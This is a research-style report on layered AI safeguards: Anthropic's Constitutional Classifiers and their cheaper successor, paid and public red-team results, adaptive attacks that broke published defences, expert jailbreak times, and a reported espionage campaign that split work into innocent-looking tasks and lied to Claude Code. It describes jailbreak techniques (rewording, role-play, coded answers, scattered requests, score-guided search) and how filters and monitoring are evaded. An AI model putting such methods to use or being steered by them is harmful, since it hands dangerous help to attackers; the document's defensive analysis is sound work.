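Golchin and Wetter, Unit 42 and Cisco mostly tested guardrails one at a time, but a commercial assistant usually has several. The best-documented combination is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of content filters around a model that also refuses harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, the 2025 version cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added about 24% to the computation required. The 2026 version adds about 1%. Members of the public still broke the 2025 version within a week, and experts with automated tools broke an intermediate version of the 2026 system.

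The strongest filters have raised the time an expert needs to jailbreak a model from minutes to hours, mainly for requests about biological and chemical weapons. There is much less evidence about other subjects or about layers such as account monitoring.

### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss. A shop's constitution might let the model discuss today's prices and how sales work in general, but not next week's prices.

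A language model without refusal training then writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks, including some that take several messages. They also add a large pool of ordinary messages.

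A filter is less likely to learn to react to alarming words instead of learning the rule if its training examples include the same forbidden request in many wordings and some harmless text on related subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of rewriting generally improved the filters.

They train two filters on this data: an input classifier that checks the user's message and an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading a harmless answer before the model has finished it.

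To train the output classifier, the researchers minimise

loss = λ × (next-token error) + Σ error(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*, and the sum runs over every token. The first term keeps the filter good at predicting ordinary text, and λ sets its weight. For the last quarter of training, *p*ₜ is the highest estimate so far instead of the current one. This matches how the filter works in use, where a reassuring next sentence can't undo a stop. In the shop, the estimate might already be high after "On Monday, the blue kettle will cost", before the model has written the price.

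### What the first version stopped

Anthropic first paid people to attack a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a subject. An answer counted towards a payout if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

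The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it was far too strict for a real product.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A layered system therefore also depends on the software that connects its layers.

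Sharma and colleagues later took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and tried them against different combinations of layers.

| Layers | ASR |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference to these prompts, and the input classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past it. The output classifier then stopped about three-quarters of the rest. Even the model without refusal training rarely gave a harmful answer, as the study counted them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. The rates are averages over all kinds of attempts, so they don't show how well the best attacker did.

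The most successful participants mostly reworded their questions to sound innocent or got the model to write very long answers, which scored well because they covered so much. The rewording is close to intent laundering, but here it had to get past several layers of defence. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores implied. They blame the grading more than the filters, which may be right, though they designed both.

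To make a version that a company could afford to run, Anthropic trained filters from a smaller model on rules about chemical weapons alone, and greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects. This is the version that cut the ASR from 86% to 4.4% in a test with automatically generated jailbreaks. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic says wasn't statistically significant. It increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

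The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when the researchers applied it to the prototype's broader rules. The rate for rules covering one kind of weapon is therefore a poor guide to the rate for rules covering everything a company forbids.

In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get a model with these safeguards to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. For five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

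The best methods included role-play and replacing incriminating words with innocent ones, which are close to the two changes that make up intent laundering. Rewording can therefore get past refusal and two filters together, but only about 1% of participants answered all eight questions. That share of participants can't be compared directly with Golchin and Wetter's success rates against refusal alone, which are measured per request.

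Real attackers would have a harder time in some ways, though they would not be limited to a week. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but a company could investigate suspicious users and update its filters.

### Partial jailbreaks

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic's first challenge required a universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

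Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs correct, detailed help with nearly all of them. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all *N* steps is 0.6^*N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The researchers' own model, which they describe as illustrative, also allows for partial answers.

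The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. Someone with relevant training could fill in missing steps himself, and someone who failed at one step could try a different jailbreak. The argument also doesn't apply to the shop, because the customer wants only one price and a jailbreak that works once on the kettle is enough.

A proposed industry scale would distinguish between these cases, at least for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first score matters most. A jailbreak that produced only what an attacker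 could get elsewhere would score zero on that criterion, however often it worked. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

### A cheaper second version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the older design was vulnerable because it checked questions and answers separately. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking text and had the model put them together. Others had the model answer in coded language. If the customer got the assistant to refer to prices as temperatures, for example, an output filter that hadn't seen the earlier messages would let through "It will be 30 degrees on Monday".

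Disguises like these also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get wrong instructions. But the difference between the two attacks suggests someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In the shop example, it would have the context needed to interpret "temperature". It used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so they put a filter that needs less compute in front of it and sent on only the exchanges it flagged, about 10% of traffic. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first filter can have a low threshold.

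In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a model reads and writes, it calculates long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. It costs almost nothing because the model has already done most of the calculation. If the score is high enough, an external classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

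final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier did better together than either did alone, because their mistakes overlap less than those of two external classifiers. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal state is harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the tests of the probe alone used a fixed collection of past jailbreaks, so nobody was trying to fool it specifically.

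The next table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The computing figures are relative to the older pair of filters.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
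| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is very large, and its measurement doesn't depend on a handful of jailbreaks. The improvement in security is less certain. The final design had only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, so the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the oldest design's rate. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. All three new designs had lower rates than the old one, so they may well be more secure, but these figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

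Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, comparing the final design's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But the older design in this table refused only 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third within the same set of tests. The final design also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

Its refusal rate is still only one message in 2,000. At that rate, the shop would block about five of its 9,900 harmless messages a day. A real shop should expect to block more, because most customers ask about prices, which is close to the forbidden subject, while few people who use Claude ask about anything close to chemical weapons.

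No participant in Anthropic's paid tests found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the version with two external classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The absence of a universal jailbreak in a paid test therefore doesn't show that none can be found.

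### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested. If the shop blocked 1,000 known tricks, it could report an attack success rate of zero, but a customer who knew how the filter worked would write something that wasn't on the list.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The programs got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

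For example, two defences that changed the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. When training covers only known attacks, an attacker can look for one it didn't cover. Rahman and colleagues' multi-turn training had a similar limit, since it worked best against the attack that supplied its examples.

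Nasr and colleagues also tested four standalone filters that look for malicious instructions. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office policies, so a filter couldn't have blocked them without also blocking a lot of harmless text. The search used a genetic algorithm in which a language model wrote the alterations, so it gives a better idea than Unit 42's test of what selection can achieve. The attacks also got past several guardrails used together. The researchers conclude that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

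These rates are for a very well-equipped attacker. After each attempt, the search received the filter's confidence score, which a customer of a commercial service wouldn't normally see. The researchers also assumed plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much it would cost, but a company would need to know both.

More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Anthropic's paid tests were also adaptive, because participants could keep changing their approach, and in the 2025 round they knew how the system was built. Those tests are therefore much better evidence than a fixed list of jailbreaks, but participants in a paid programme don't find everything, as experts showed by breaking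 the later version.

### How long an expert needs

A determined attacker usually finds a way through, so how long an attack takes may be more informative than whether it is possible. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives these times for tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body which published it and which examines leading models. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

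An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that got answers about biological misuse from one model. Getting such answers from a model released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. This comparison involves only two models, and the institute didn't find the same progress everywhere, since simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

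Even a single model can be much better defended on one subject than on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Companies have put their strongest filters where they think the danger is greatest, so a bank or a shop can learn little about its own assistant from the seven-hour figure.

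The institute found that models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The effort a company put into its defences mattered more. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, if it can process a language or code that its filter can't. Open-weight models are harder still to protect, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusals and leave out the filters.

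Expert time is also an incomplete measure. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, anyone can use it within minutes, until the company fixes it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools need little supervision, hours of human work will become a less useful measure than the cost of running the tools.

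FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, the organisation tested four leading models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Closing that gap doesn't seem to require new inventions, because the minimum standard FAR.AI proposed consists only of defences that at least one developer already uses.

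Fable 5 did well on the leaderboard, although some attacks on it succeeded in the earlier red-team study. The two results are compatible because the leaderboard covers three dangerous subjects and counts an attack as successful only if it reliably gets help from the model, while the red-team study counted individual successes.

The stakes have risen for cyberattacks in particular. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated attack on a company network in just over five hours without human help. The institute had spent five months building the test. It ran the model without the usual safeguards and with nobody defending the network, so the result shows what the safeguards need to prevent but doesn't measure how well they prevent it.

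### The four attacks against each layer

Most of this evidence comes from people who could use any method, so it rarely shows how a particular layer performs against a particular attack. In the table, "measured" means somebody published a result for that layer against that attack, and "argued" means the claim rests on reasoning or on results from something similar.

| Layer | Intent laundering | Fuzzing | Multi-turn attacks | Slowing down guards |
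|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output filter** | Measured, mixed with other attacks | Argued (measured for input filters) | Measured, mixed with other attacks | Argued |
| **Conversation-level classifier** | Measured, mixed with other attacks | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| **Account monitoring** | Argued | Argued | Argued | Attacker needs no account |
| **Rate limits** | Argued | Argued | Measured | Attacker sends no requests |
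| **Limits on the agent** | Argued | Argued | Argued | Measured only for blocking on timeout |

**Output filters** should help against laundering and fuzzing because the attacker can disguise a question more easily than a useful answer. Anthropic's tests partly support this, since the output classifier stopped most of what the input classifier had missed, including some reworded requests. But the attacker can also ask for a disguised answer. A filter adds less to a model's own refusals when both miss the same attacks, as the limits calculated from Unit 42's data show. In a multi-turn attack, an output filter may receive only harmless fragments, as with the coloured labels.

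Filters that return only a score, such as Anthropic's probe, should be hard to slow down, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Anthropic tested the probe against text planted for that purpose.

**Conversation-level classifiers** could connect the label colour with its meaning. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier reads the whole conversation, but they don't report separate results for gradual escalation or for requests split over several messages. It would miss questions asked in separate chats. OpenAI's safety summaries could connect those questions, but the reported gains don't cover attackers trying to avoid notice.

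Fuzzing is little more effective over a conversation than in a single prompt, so a conversation-level classifier has no obvious advantage over an ordinary filter against it. If the classifier writes out its reasoning, a longer conversation may give an attacker more room to plant text that slows it down.

**Account monitoring** tracks what a user does over time. The UK AI Security Institute lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies may use, and Anthropic suggests investigating people who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Neither reports how often this catches attackers or wrongly flags other users. The account suspensions in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are only indirect evidence that monitoring works.

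Monitoring should work best against fuzzing, since 100 failed variants of one question are easy to notice. It should do less against laundering, because if the first rewrite succeeds, no layer has flagged anything to investigate. A patient multi-turn attacker may also never trigger a refusal, and attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts. Researchers, nurses or novelists may set off a filter repeatedly for good reasons, so a company that closed accounts automatically would punish some legitimate users.

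The company could defend against planted text that slows down a guard by monitoring pages instead of accounts, and by stopping its agents from reading any page that has delayed several checks.

**Rate limits** most clearly help against attacks that need many attempts. If a variant works 1% of the time, a limit of ten attempts a day leaves an attacker with about a 10% chance of success each day, which gives the company time to notice the attacker. In *MT-JailBench*, limiting conversations to ten messages weakened X-Teaming but hardly affected Crescendo. A limit low enough to stop Crescendo would also interrupt ordinary conversations.

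**Limits on the agent** can prevent harm even when an attack succeeds. If the assistant that talks to customers can't look up next week's prices, no rewording or conversation will get it to reveal them. The shop could give its staff a separate assistant with access to the prices. This is less convenient and means running two systems, but it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

The same approach can't remove knowledge that is already in the model, so it offers no protection against a request for weapon-making instructions. It also doesn't help if the agent needs a dangerous power to do its job. A shop's assistant that edits product pages must be able to change them, so the shop can only require a completed check or a human decision first. Zhou and colleagues tested a crude version of this rule on a web agent by blocking every action whose check timed out. The attacker could stop much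 of the agent's work but couldn't get those actions through unreviewed.

### Rewording and task-splitting in real attacks

In the best-known documented case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, a group that the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, and falsely told the model that they were doing defensive work for a security company. They broke into a small number of the targets.

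Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September and closed the attackers' accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. Its investigation stopped a campaign that the model's refusals hadn't, but only after some of the break-ins had happened. This description comes from Anthropic itself, whose model the attackers used, and one detected case isn't enough to estimate how many others went unnoticed.

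This case weakens the idea that split requests are mainly a problem for test sets. Each task could pass as ordinary security work, so a filter that examined them one at a time would have had little basis for blocking them. The evidence of an attack was in the combination of tasks and the choice of targets, and a classifier that reads only one conversation may not have access to either.

The Jakarta Post also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but doesn't explain how the attackers got help from a model. The attackers may have used a jailbreak, a model without safeguards, or requests that no guardrail would have refused.
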